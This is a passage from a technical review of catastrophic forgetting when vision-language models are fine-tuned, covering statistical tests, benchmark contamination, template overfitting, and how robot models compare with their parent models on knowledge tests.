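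A handful of resamples is too few to estimate a spread. With five normally distributed values, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. A thousand resamples would take only seconds, because each one reuses scores that the experimenter already has.

Every bootstrap resample uses the same trained models, so the bootstrap estimates how much the scores would vary with a different set of questions. It doesn't measure how much they would vary if Singh repeated the robot training with another seed, which would put the examples in a different order and produce a slightly different model.

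Beyer and colleagues give some idea of how much scores might vary between runs. They fine-tuned the first PaliGemma on OK-VQA five times with the same settings, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If Singh's runs varied by the same amount, a fall of 0.54 would be 1.8 standard deviations, before counting any noise from the questions. The gap of 0.29 between LoRA and stop-gradient would be well within normal variation between two runs. This comparison is rough, because training directly on OK-VQA pulls every run towards good OK-VQA answers, while robot training does not.

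### Paired tests and equivalence

All five models answered the same questions, so a paired test is the natural way to compare them. It uses the difference between two models' scores on each question, like the paired comparison of losses on the cache. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}}$$

The p-value is the probability of getting a $t$ at least this far from zero if the two models were equally accurate on questions of this kind. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if $p$ is below 0.05.

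The same fall in accuracy can be significant or not, depending on how many individual scores changed. If the stop-gradient model lost full credit on 64 questions and gained it on 37, the net loss would be 27 questions and the standard error would be 0.20 points. The fall of 0.54 points would then be 2.7 standard errors, which is good evidence of a real decline. If the model instead lost full credit on 214 questions and gained it on 187, the net loss would still be 27, but the standard error would be 0.40 points and the fall only 1.3 standard errors.

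If a paired test of AEGIS against the reference model gave $p = 0.72$, there would be no good evidence of a difference. That is weaker than evidence of no difference, because a test with too few questions can miss a real effect. The same limit applies when two scores match within statistical noise. On 50 questions, the naive model's fall of 2.79 points would amount to 1.4 questions, and a paired test would almost certainly give a high p-value, but that would not show that naive fine-tuning is harmless.

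To show equivalence, an experimenter must first choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one to reject a fall in accuracy larger than the margin and the other to reject a rise larger than the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. For retention, only the first test is needed, because an improvement is not a problem. In this experiment, a reasonable margin would have to be smaller than LoRA's fall of 0.83 points, because Singh counts that as measurable degradation.

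AEGIS would pass with a margin of 0.5 points. Its difference is 0.08, so the supposed p-value of 0.72 would imply a standard error of about 0.22. The 90% interval would then run from −0.29 to 0.45, which is within the margin.

A higher p-value is not stronger evidence of equivalence. If more individual scores had changed, so that the standard error was 0.40, the p-value would be even higher, at 0.84, but the interval would run from −0.58 to 0.74 and AEGIS would fail.

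Comparing each method with the reference also doesn't establish which method is best. If AEGIS shows no significant fall and LoRA does, the difference between the two may still not be significant. Checking this requires a paired test of the two models, whose accuracies differ by 0.91 points. Even a successful equivalence test would apply only to these particular trained models, because none of these calculations includes the variation between runs.

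### Out-of-distribution from what?

Singh describes OK-VQA as an out-of-distribution test. Both OK-VQA and VQA v2 are clearly out-of-distribution for the robot data, so the label suggests that OK-VQA also differs from VQA v2, which supplied the cached questions and the 3,000 examples for AEGIS's anchor.

OK-VQA has different questions from VQA v2, but both use COCO photographs. VQA v2 covers the same two COCO splits from which Marino and colleagues took their pictures, so nearly every picture in OK-VQA probably appears in VQA v2 with other questions. If Singh's anchor examples came from the VQA v2 validation split, about one in eight would show a picture from the OK-VQA test set. This overlap is unlikely to have helped AEGIS much, since the anchor stores only averages and variances. But it means OK-VQA can't show whether AEGIS protects the model's ability to deal with unfamiliar pictures.

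Google kept OK-VQA out of pre-training, but the later tuning of Singh's "mix" checkpoint may have included it. Beyer and colleagues write that the first mix model was trained on "a subset" of their fine-tuning tasks. Those fine-tuning tasks include OK-VQA, with 9,009 training questions, but they don't list which ones are in the subset. Google's *Model page* for the first PaliGemma refers only to a mixture of the fine-tuning tasks.

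The documents for PaliGemma 2, the generation that Singh used, are no more specific. The model card on Hugging Face and the announcement by Sanseviero and Steiner list types of tasks, such as captioning and question answering, but no datasets. Hugging Face's *PaliGemma 2 Mix* (2025) mentions "a mix of academic datasets". It is unclear from these sources whether the mix included OK-VQA's training questions.

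The scores are some circumstantial evidence that Singh's reference model had trained on OK-VQA. It got 60.15%, about four points below the 64.2% that Hugging Face lists for the same size of PaliGemma 2 after fine-tuning on OK-VQA alone. Beyer and colleagues trained a single model on many tasks at once, and it scored 67.0% on OK-VQA when the prompt indicated the task and 58.9% when it didn't. A general model that had trained on OK-VQA might therefore score about 60%, but so might one that had trained only on similar datasets. The scoring methods may also differ, since Beyer and colleagues describe their OK-VQA measure as exact-match accuracy.

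The same doubt applies to the loss cache. Beyer and colleagues used both the training and validation questions when they fine-tuned on VQA v2. If the mix also included both, the original model may already have trained on some of Singh's 100 cached questions and on the photographs in the OK-VQA test set. The cache would still be held out from the robot training.

OK-VQA can still test retention, because forgetting covers any ability the model had before fine-tuning, including one it learned from OK-VQA's own training questions. But if the mix included OK-VQA, the 2.79 points that the naive model lost may partly reflect a specialised skill from the checkpoint's last stage of tuning, such as giving the short answers that OK-VQA's workers tended to write. The loss is better evidence of damage to general knowledge if the mix left OK-VQA out. Using a checkpoint with a published list of tuning data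 would remove the doubt, as would using questions written after the checkpoint's release about photographs taken after it.

### Robustness is not retention

FRAMES-VQA, a 2025 benchmark by Chengyue Huang and colleagues, also includes OK-VQA but uses the term "out-of-distribution" for a different purpose. They fine-tune models on VQA v2, then test them on other question-answering datasets, which they divide into near and far, with OK-VQA among the far ones. The near datasets stay close to VQA v2, for instance by using edited versions of its pictures or changing how often each answer is correct.

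To put a number on the difference, they use the Mahalanobis distance. A model first converts each picture, question, or combination of the two into a vector $z$. The distance from the training data is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector of the training examples and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A difference counts for more in a direction where the training examples are all alike. If they have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 3 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated, a shift of 2 in the first gives a distance of 2, while a shift of 3 in the second gives a distance of only 1.

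This distance depends on which training data it is measured from and which model produces the vectors. OK-VQA's questions are far from VQA v2's, but its pictures should be close because they come from the same collection. Neither distance indicates how far OK-VQA is from Singh's robot data or from PaliGemma's pre-training data.

FRAMES-VQA is about robustness, meaning how well a skill that the model has just learned carries over to unfamiliar examples. Singh's experiment is about retention, because the model learned to answer questions first and to control a robot afterwards. The two require different subtractions:

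$$\text{robustness gap} = A_{\text{ft}}(\text{VQA v2}) - A_{\text{ft}}(\text{OK-VQA})$$

$$F_{\text{acc}} = A_{\text{ref}}(\text{OK-VQA}) - A_{\text{ft}}(\text{OK-VQA})$$

The robustness gap compares one model's accuracy on two tests, so it can be large even when $F_{\text{acc}}$, which compares the models before and after fine-tuning on one test, shows no forgetting. Suppose a model scores 40% on OK-VQA, and fine-tuning on VQA v2 raises this to 50% while bringing its VQA v2 score to 80%. The fine-tuned model has a robustness gap of 30 points, but its forgetting is −10 because its OK-VQA score improved. A low OK-VQA score after fine-tuning is therefore evidence of forgetting only if the model scored higher before.

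Singh reports the original model's score on OK-VQA, so the results measure retention. AEGIS ended within a tenth of a point of that score, although OK-VQA questions need much more outside knowledge than those in VQA v2. This suggests that AEGIS protects more than the kind of question in its anchor, at least when the photographs are similar.

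## Separating new images from new questions: the ImageNet experiment

OK-VQA can't show whether a fine-tuned model has more trouble with new questions or new images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to name the object in an image, then tested it on familiar and new images, each with familiar and new questions. With a small learning rate, the model kept nearly all its accuracy on new images. But its accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on new questions about familiar images, apparently in part because it had learned to name the object regardless of the question.

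### The two-by-two design

The main model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters. The training pictures came from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues paired every photograph with the same multiple-choice question, "What is the class of this image?", and an instruction to answer with a single letter from A to D. To make the wrong options plausible, they used CLIP to find the five incorrect class names that best matched the picture and picked three of them at random. Training made one pass through the data, in about 80,000 steps of 16 pictures each.

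The tests fall into four cells:

| | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar question** | ImageNet validation set, ImageNetV2 | Flowers102, Stanford Cars, Caltech101 |
| **New questions** | ImageWikiQA | MMMU, VMCBench |

"Familiar" here means in-distribution for the ImageNet fine-tuning data. The model had very probably seen plenty of flowers and cars in pre-training.

The three datasets at the top right use the same question as in training and differ only in their pictures and class names. MMMU contains questions from many academic disciplines, and VMCBench consists of automatically generated multiple-choice questions.

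The bottom-left cell depends on a single dataset, ImageWikiQA, which Zhang, Unell and colleagues built for *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024). They gave GPT-4 the Wikipedia text for each ImageNet class and had it write five questions that say "this object" instead of naming the class. They kept a question only if GPT-4 could answer it when told the class name but not without it. In one example, the image shows a guinea pig, and the options for the object's native region are South America, Africa, Asia and Australia. The final set has 2,000 four-option questions, so guessing scores 25%.

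To answer such a question, the model has to recognise the animal and recall where it comes from. Fine-tuning on ImageNet makes recognising the animal easier, so the score on ImageWikiQA should go up if nothing else changed. Even an unchanged score would suggest that the model had got worse at something.

Every test in the grid is multiple choice, like the training questions. A model that could no longer write its own answers, as OK-VQA requires, could still do well in all four cells.

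### Seven ways of fine-tuning the same model

Li and colleagues trained different parts of the model at different learning rates. Before training, the model scored 80.11% on the ImageNet validation questions. The last two columns of this table give the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points, under the paper's labels.

| Part trained | Method and learning rate | ImageNet accuracy (%) | New questions, familiar images | New questions, new images |
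|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | full, $10^{-5}$ | 91.56 | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| Language model | full, $10^{-6}$ | 91.37 | +1.06 | −1.51 |
| Language model | LoRA, $10^{-4}$ | 91.08 | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Image encoder | full, $10^{-5}$ | 91.08 | −9.90 | −2.76 |
| Image encoder | full, $10^{-6}$ | 90.96 | −1.36 | +0.49 |
| Connecting layer | full, $10^{-5}$ | 89.68 | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Connecting layer | full, $10^{-6}$ | 86.86 | +0.26 | +0.05 |

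In the first row, the model's score on MMMU and VMCBench fell 33.64 points, from 61.82% to about 28%, which is little better than guessing among four options. At a tenth of the learning rate, the score fell only 1.51 points, and the model learned the ImageNet task almost as well. LoRA also avoided most of the damage, but it used a different learning rate and batch size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA itself.

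Li and colleagues conclude that a model can learn the new task fully without losing its old abilities, but that may depend on the task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that simply lowering the learning rate in text models reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the new task too low to be competitive. ImageNet is a fairly easy test of the trade-off, because the original model could already answer four out of five questions.

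### A column that contradicts the text

The table gives a gain of 1.06 points on new questions about familiar images for full fine-tuning at $10^{-6}$. ImageWikiQA is the only dataset in that cell, but the paper's text reports that accuracy on it fell from 53.35% to 42.95% with the same settings, a loss of 10.40 points. The two figures can't both be right, and the same mismatch appears in another manuscript of the study, Li, Zhang and colleagues' *Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*.

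The most likely explanation is a mislabelled column. A separate table in the paper gives the model's average on Flowers102, Stanford Cars and Caltech101 as 86.80% before fine-tuning and 87.87% after. This gain of 1.07 points matches the disputed figure except for rounding. The explanation also fits the written findings, according to which small learning rates and LoRA prevent forgetting on new *images*, but accuracy on ImageWikiQA drops even with these settings.

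If so, the whole column measures performance on familiar questions about new images. The loss of 16.56 points at $10^{-5}$ would then be a loss on flowers, cars and everyday objects, and LoRA's gain of 0.46 would not be evidence about ImageWikiQA. Only a correction or a rerun can confirm this, and a rerun is possible because the code and datasets are public.

With the figures that the paper gives elsewhere, the results for full fine-tuning at $10^{-6}$ are:

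| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar question, familiar images (ImageNetV2) | 75.29 | 86.72 | +11.43 |
| Familiar question, new images | 86.80 | 87.87 | +1.07 |
| New questions, familiar images (ImageWikiQA) | 53.35 | 42.95 | −10.40 |
| New questions, new images | 61.82 | 60.31 | −1.51 |

The loss on ImageWikiQA, a net 208 of the 2,000 questions, is too large to be explained by the chance selection of test questions. Even if the model lost every question it used to get right, the paired standard error would be at most about 2.2 points, and the fall would still be nearly five standard errors. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests because ImageWikiQA can use the same question with up to three different pictures, so its questions aren't all independent.

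The small gain on new images is harder to interpret because the model had just been trained on that exact question 1.28 million times. It may have become better at answering this kind of question while becoming slightly worse at recognising flowers.

### The distractor test

Fine-tuning may have erased facts the model needed, which would explain why it did worse on questions about the very objects it had just learned to recognise. Alternatively, the model may still have had the facts but stopped responding to the question. Li and colleagues call this second possibility task-specific overfitting. It is also known as template overfitting, and it means that a model gives the kind of answer it was fine-tuned to give, whatever the prompt asks.

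Zhai and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023. Besides the model that called an aeroplane "8", other models, fine-tuned on different image sets, identified an aeroplane as a butterfly or an aircraft carrier, although neither was among the permitted answers listed in the prompt.

To test for it, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each ImageWikiQA question with the object's correct class name. In the guinea pig example, the options might become South America, Africa, Asia and guinea pig. The new option correctly describes the picture, but it is not a region, so anyone who reads the question can rule it out. They gave both versions of the test to the original model and the model fine-tuned at $10^{-6}$.

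| Model | Ordinary options (%) | With the class name as a wrong option (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.25 | 42.05 | −11.20 |
| After fine-tuning | 42.95 | 5.55 | −37.40 |

(The paper gives the original model's score as 53.25% here and 53.35% elsewhere, a difference of two questions.)

The original model already chose the class name by mistake fairly often, and the fine-tuned model did so on most questions. The fine-tuned model's score of 5.55% means 111 correct answers out of 2,000, while a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would get about 500. A model can score that far below chance only by systematically preferring a wrong option, and Li and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model chose the class name much more often than the original did.

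As a rough estimate, the original model chose the class name on about 21% of the questions and the fine-tuned model on about 87%. This assumes that the class name was as likely to replace a right answer as a wrong one.

Comparing the two versions of the test gives the best evidence that fine-tuning didn't erase the model's knowledge. The fine-tuned model got 859 of the ordinary questions right, but it got at least 748 of those same questions wrong when the class name was available. Its weights were the same both times, so it can't have lost any facts in between.

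Some of those 859 answers were presumably lucky guesses. The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model either can answer a question or picks at random from the four options. On that assumption, the fine-tuned model could answer about 480 of the questions and guessed about 380 more correctly. In the second test it gave 111 correct answers. Even if none of those were guesses, it must have chosen the class name on roughly 370 other questions that it could answer.

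### What the test can't decide

The fine-tuned model lost 10.40 points on the ordinary questions, which don't offer the class name. The distractor test shows that the model has a strong tendency to name the object, but it doesn't show that this tendency caused the original loss.

When no option names the object, the naming habit might still lead the model to choose whichever option it most closely associates with the name, such as the country that appears most often alongside "guinea pig" in its training data. But fine-tuning could also have damaged some of the facts while creating the habit. By the same correction for guessing, the model knew about 760 of the answers before fine-tuning and about 480 afterwards. The distractor test doesn't show what caused this drop of about 280.

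Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that accuracy at a single moment in training can't distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. Distinguishing them requires making the knowledge easier to reach and testing whether it appears.

One way to separate recalling a fact from recognising a picture is to name the object in the question and test the model before and after ImageNet training. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the class name to an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, it scored 55.9% on ImageWikiQA. A cleaner test would leave out the picture and ask in plain text where guinea pigs come from. If the fine-tuned model did as well as the original, that would show it had kept the fact.

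The other option is to retrain the model briefly, as in the early tests of savings. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) did this with text models that appeared to have lost an earlier task within 150 steps of training on a new one. After retraining, accuracy on the earlier task was near 100% for checkpoints from those 150 steps and 96% for the checkpoint from the end of training on the new task, so nearly all the knowledge had survived. For ImageWikiQA, the retraining questions would have to be about objects that aren't in the test. Otherwise the model might just have learned the answers again.

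### Mixing in other kinds of question

If the problem comes from pairing every picture with the same question, training on more varied questions should reduce it. Li and colleagues tried this at the same learning rate of $10^{-6}$, replacing half the ImageNet examples with examples from one of three other datasets. They also trained a model on half the ImageNet data alone, to check whether any benefit came simply from less ImageNet training.

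Flowers102, which has new images but the same kind of question, improved the ImageWikiQA score only slightly. OCR-VQA, whose questions are about text in images, helped more. LLaVA-665K, a collection of 665,000 examples with many kinds of instruction, helped most. ImageWikiQA accuracy improved markedly as LLaVA-665K's share of the training data rose to 50%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed within about a point of its level without mixing. Raising the share to 70% brought no further benefit.

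This pattern supports the diagnosis of template overfitting. Training a model to read text in pictures is unlikely to teach it where guinea pigs live, but it does require the model to attend to the question. Training on flower images, which didn't require this, barely helped.

This evidence is still indirect, because the varied examples were mixed in during fine-tuning. They may also have limited damage to stored facts by penalising weight changes that made the model worse at other tasks. The results show how to prevent the loss, but not whether the facts survived in the model trained on ImageNet alone.

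Zhang and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, had reported a similar result for LLaVA-1.5-7B in 2024. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the model's ImageWikiQA score from 38.0% to 30.6%, while training on ImageNet and LLaVA-665K together raised it to 49.8%. The second model scored higher because it recognized the objects better and could still answer questions about them. So a model that only returns to its original score on this test after ImageNet training may not have fully recovered.

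### Is forgetting "largely not a problem"?

In *Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is "largely not a problem" for vision-language models. In the March 2026 version, they are a little more cautious, writing that concerns about it are often overstated. In both versions, they make an exception for new questions about familiar images.

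The claim holds up fairly well for new images. Li and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning at $10^{-6}$ on two other models:

| Model | Familiar question, new images (%) | New questions, new images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.80 → 87.87 | 61.82 → 60.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35 → 91.24 | 62.57 → 62.62 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.44 → 70.05 | 41.45 → 37.73 |

The two Qwen models lost very little. LLaVA's fall of 3.72 points is more serious because its starting score of 41.45% wasn't far above guessing. If guessing scores about 25%, LLaVA lost over a fifth of its margin above chance.

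They also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on two kinds of images that it could hardly interpret at first. Its accuracy rose from 18.15% to 84.34% on microscope images of white blood cells and from 25.61% to 51.33% on identifying instruments in videos of pituitary surgery. Accuracy on MMMU and VMCBench fell by only 0.63 and 0.26 points. These results are stronger evidence than the ImageNet result that a model can learn a lot without forgetting much, because the model had much more to learn from these images.

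However, averaging the two benchmarks can hide a larger loss on one of them. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions with open-ended answers, the average fell by 2.22 points. The score fell by 1.00 point on VMCBench and by 3.44 points on MMMU, from 48.44% to 45.00%. It rose slightly on a smaller split of MMMU, so some of the loss may be noise. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs for any of these comparisons.

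The bigger gap is in the cell where forgetting did occur. The table that extends the results to other models leaves out ImageWikiQA, and the blood-cell and surgery experiments don't test new questions about familiar images. So the evidence that small learning rates work across models and subjects comes only from the cells where they had already worked on the first model. The 2024 result for LLaVA suggests that the weakness isn't specific to Qwen, though that experiment used different training settings.

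Li and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on five subjects in turn, starting with satellite images and ending with finance. With full fine-tuning at $10^{-6}$ and no examples from earlier subjects, accuracy on the satellite questions was 77.06% just after the model learned them and 79.10% after all five subjects. The model retained the satellite subject well, and some of the five subjects' tests require written answers instead of letters. But each test used the kind of question the model had practised for that subject, so it couldn't detect template overfitting.

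New questions about familiar images may be the most important of the four combinations in practice. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model to name blood cells will mostly show it blood cells, but someone will eventually ask whether a cell looks damaged or how many there are. If the model has overfitted to its template, it will answer "neutrophil", and high scores on flowers, cars and MMMU would not have revealed this problem.

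## Robot models compared with the vision-language models they came from

Robot fine-tuning can change a model's output more than the ImageNet training did. A model trained only on movements may stop writing usable text, and its scores on ordinary benchmarks then fall towards zero, however much it still recognises. Singh's models still wrote sensible OK-VQA answers after 1,500 steps, but some other robot models have lost this ability. Researchers have therefore also tested robot models by their actions and compared each model's results with those of its parent, the vision-language model it was fine-tuned from.

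### From 88.87% to 0.04% on yes-or-no questions

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of them, so a model that ignored the pictures and guessed would get about 50% right.

*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL scored 88.87% before robot fine-tuning and 0.04% afterwards on POPE, a benchmark of 9,000 yes-or-no questions about objects in images. If these figures are accuracies, the fine-tuned model got about four questions right. It had most likely stopped giving valid answers, because a model that still answered "yes" or "no" could score this low only by recognising the objects and then giving the opposite answer almost every time.

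However, Yu and colleagues don't specify the metric, and many POPE results use the F1 score instead:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct "yes" answers, $FP$ the number of wrong "yes" answers, and $FN$ the number of present objects the model failed to confirm. A model that answered "no" to everything would have an accuracy of 50% but an F1 score of zero. If it correctly answered "yes" for one of the 4,500 present objects and "no" to everything else, its F1 score would be 0.04%. The share of valid replies would show which of these happened.

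Neither explanation shows whether the model can still recognise a dog. To test that, an experimenter could compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of the answer, ignoring all other tokens. If "yes" became more probable relative to "no" when a dog was present, some recognition must have survived.

Yu and colleagues also mixed robot data with general image-and-text data one to one, but this didn't prevent the forgetting either. Mixing can work, though. Guo and colleagues' robot model kept most of its accuracy when only about a tenth of the examples were general.

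TwinBrainVLA keeps a frozen copy of the original model beside a trainable copy, which controls the robot and can use the frozen copy's internal states. The frozen copy's weights never change, so its POPE score can't fall and doesn't measure forgetting in the trainable copy.

### Twelve text benchmarks before and after

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, ran a wider set of text benchmarks on several robot models. One was OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned from PrismaticVLM on a large collection of robot demonstrations. Another was ECoT, a variant of OpenVLA that writes out its reasoning before it moves. The third, VLM2VLA, was their own model, fine-tuned from Gemma-3-12B. These are some of the scores:

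| Test | PrismaticVLM (parent) | OpenVLA | ECoT | Gemma-3-12B (parent) | VLM2VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 35.0 | 26.3 | 26.6 | 46.0 | 42.7 |
| MMBench, English | 66.2 | 0 | 3.7 | 76.9 | 68.5 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 55.7 | 43.0 | 4.1 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| TextVQA | 42.5 | 0 | 0 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| ChartQA | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 30.8 | 0 | 25.6 | 50.6 | 43.3 |

OpenVLA scored zero on ten of the twelve benchmarks. The two exceptions suggest that these zeros don't measure knowledge. The Chinese version of MMBench is a translation of the English one, so a model that had lost the relevant knowledge should do badly on both. OpenVLA scored 43.0 in Chinese and 0 in English. It may have learned to respond to English text with movements while still giving ordinary answers to Chinese text. The scoring software may also have treated the two versions differently. The other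 exception is MMMU, where OpenVLA scored 26.3. The standard scoring code for MMMU picks an option at random when it can't find a valid answer, so that score may come entirely from random picks.

VLM2VLA did far better, keeping at least 85% of its parent model's score on every benchmark. Hancock and colleagues kept the model's output as text by converting the robot data into written subtasks, descriptions of motion and lists of numbers such as [-0.002, -0.004, -0.023, 1.0], which give the distance to move in each direction and whether to open the gripper. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA.

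To test whether ordinary written numbers explained the retention, Hancock and colleagues trained a second version that replaced the digits 0 to 9 with ten tokens Gemma almost never uses. It scored about as well on most benchmarks, so they mainly credit LoRA. But this version still wrote its subtasks and motion descriptions in English, so the experiment doesn't show how well LoRA would preserve the capabilities of a model trained only on movements. The largest drop was on ChartQA, where the second version scored 41.8 against VLM2VLA's 58.3. Many ChartQA answers are numbers, and training may have made the model less likely to produce ordinary digits, as Han and colleagues found for tokens missing from fine-tuning data.

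ECoT shows that writing text during robot training isn't enough by itself to preserve general capabilities. The model may have overfit to a template, producing robot reasoning whatever the question. Comparing ECoT with VLM2VLA doesn't isolate the cause, because the two differ in parent model, size and training method. The robot model π0.5 scored only 10.0 on TextVQA, but this isn't evidence of forgetting without its parent model's score.

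Even when a robot model produces valid text, that text may not reveal what guides its movements. Dalal, Patel and colleagues found in *Training VLAs with Vision-Language Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* that a model could answer "left" when asked which way to move but output an upward movement for the same image. Models trained on robot data and general questions together had the same problem. The researchers attribute it to training language and movement on separate images, which does not teach the model to make them agree.

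### OpenVLA and its parent on VL-Think

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) introduces VL-Think, a simulated test in which a robot arm answers by putting a carrot on one of several boards. An instruction might name a colour, a traffic sign or a laundry symbol, and only one board matches it. The researchers placed the carrot where the arm could grasp it reliably and kept the movement equally simple throughout.

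The parent can't move an arm, so it received the first image of the same scene with a written question. It had to say whether it could see the named board and, if so, whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right. An answer counted only if both parts were correct. The table shows success rates in percent, each with an uncertainty of 2 or 3 points:

| Category | PrismaticVLM, in words | OpenVLA, by placing | Change (points) |
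|---|---|---|---|
| Public information signs | 62 | 24 | −38 |
| Weather icons | 62 | 32 | −30 |
| Arrows | 47 | 26 | −21 |
| Shapes | 59 | 40 | −19 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29 | −19 |
| Laundry symbols | 37 | 30 | −7 |
| Odd or even numbers | 45 | 43 | −2 |
| Colours | 69 | 69 | 0 |

Kachaev and colleagues describe a marked drop in every category except colour. That overstates the result for odd and even numbers, where the difference is within the uncertainty. The parent model had hardly any ability to lose on laundry symbols, because it did little better than guessing among three positions.

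They suggest that the models kept their knowledge of colour because robots use it. Many robot instructions require telling a red block from a green one, but few require recognising the "do not bleach" symbol. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how often each concept appeared in the robot data.

The colour result also helps distinguish failures of knowledge from failures of movement. OpenVLA put the carrot on the correct board in 69% of the colour trials, so it can complete the movement at least that often. If it completes the movement equally often with public information signs, its 24% success rate there means that it chose the correct board in 24% to 35% of completed placements. Guessing among three boards would give about 33%, so failed movements alone probably don't explain the loss.

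Kachaev and colleagues treat the parent's score as an approximate upper bound, but the parent and the robot model are scored on different tests. When they fine-tuned OpenVLA with a method for preserving its visual features, it reached 82% on colours, well above the parent's 69%. An unchanged score of 69% therefore doesn't establish that fine-tuning left OpenVLA's knowledge of colours unchanged.

### Act2Answer's choice between two pictures

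The Act2Answer protocol, from *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to more kinds of knowledge. It uses 1,720 questions adapted from existing benchmarks, including OK-VQA and VL-Think. In each trial, two pictures lie on a table, and the robot has to move a cube onto the right one. Instructions include "Put the cube on the more smiling person" and "Put the cube on dryer grass".

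They kept the instructions short and removed pictures with details too small for a robot model to see at low resolution. They also ran every question twice, swapping the left and right pictures the second time, so a robot that always chose the same side would get 50%, the same as one that guessed. They counted a score as different from 50% only if it was more than 1.96 standard errors away, which is 5.7 points for the 300 trials in most categories. The two versions of a question aren't independent, so a more cautious threshold, based on the 150 distinct questions, is 8.0 points.

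Kachaev and colleagues tested seven robot models and nine vision-language models. The vision-language models answered in words, choosing the letter for left or right. The table gives the accuracies of OpenVLA and its parent, in percent, together with those of an OpenVLA that they fine-tuned further on a small set of pick-and-place demonstrations:

| Category | PrismaticVLM, in words | OpenVLA, by placing | OpenVLA after further fine-tuning |
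|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96 | 89 | 82 |
| Shape | 85 | 64 | 53 |
| Celebrity | 99 | 50 | 42 |
| Time | 96 | 49 | 37 |
| Emotion | 82 | 48 | 41 |
| Living world | 82 | 52 | 45 |
| Traffic | 76 | 46 | 46 |
| Public information | 75 | 49 | 47 |
| Symmetry | 67 | 45 | 38 |
| State | 61 | 49 | 44 |
| Attribute | 59 | 51 | 45 |
| Counting | 52 | 48 | 46 |

OpenVLA scored zero on ten text benchmarks, but its 89% on colour shows that it can evidently still recognise things in pictures and act on them. On ten of the twelve categories here, though, it did no better than chance. It fell furthest behind its parent in recognising celebrities, by 49 points, and reading clocks, by 47. The parent was also close to chance on counting, so the 4-point gap there is little evidence that OpenVLA kept the ability to count.

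Most of the other robot models also scored well on colour and near chance on much else. Magma was the main exception, with 94% on celebrities and 77% on time. It was trained on a mix of robot data and general image-and-text data, as were Xiaomi-Robotics-R0 and InternVLA-M1. Kachaev and colleagues report that these three did better on average than models trained mostly on robot data. Much of that advantage comes from Magma, though, and InternVLA-M1 scored only 49% on time and 52% on celebrities. The models also started from different vision-language models and used different robot data, so the comparison doesn't establish how much the mixed training helped.

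### Missed placements and side preferences

The results after further fine-tuning show how a control problem can look like lost knowledge. OpenVLA's score on time fell from 49% to 37%, but even at 49% it had shown no usable knowledge of clocks. A preference for one side can't explain the drop, because the swapped trials would bring the average back to 50%. The model must either have missed both pictures more often or have systematically preferred the wrong one, and the first seems more likely.

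Kachaev and colleagues' definition of success allows for this, because a cube can land near the correct picture, near the wrong one, or near neither. But their main table gives only the share that landed near the correct picture. Reporting all three shares would allow a second calculation:

$$\text{choice accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a robot puts the cube on the correct picture in 45% of trials, on the wrong one in 25%, and misses both in 30%. Its 45% success rate looks slightly worse than guessing, but it was correct in 64% of the trials where it put the cube on a picture. Even this figure could mislead if the robot missed both pictures more often on harder questions.

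The miss rate could easily vary between categories, since unfamiliar pictures may disrupt the movement itself. When Kachaev and colleagues made the pictures 40% larger, OpenVLA's colour score dropped from 89% to 71%, and the score of another robot model, π0, dropped from 86% to 67%. The weights were the same, so neither model had lost any knowledge. The colour score is therefore also a weaker basis for the earlier estimate of how often OpenVLA completes a movement in other categories.

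A preference for one side can hide knowledge in a different way. On symmetry questions, the robot model SpatialVLA scored 90% in one arrangement and 0% in the other. This gap shows that it was not choosing at random, even though its 45% average is close to what guessing would produce. The model may have been unable to judge symmetry, or its preference for one side may have overridden that ability.

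### What a fair comparison holds constant

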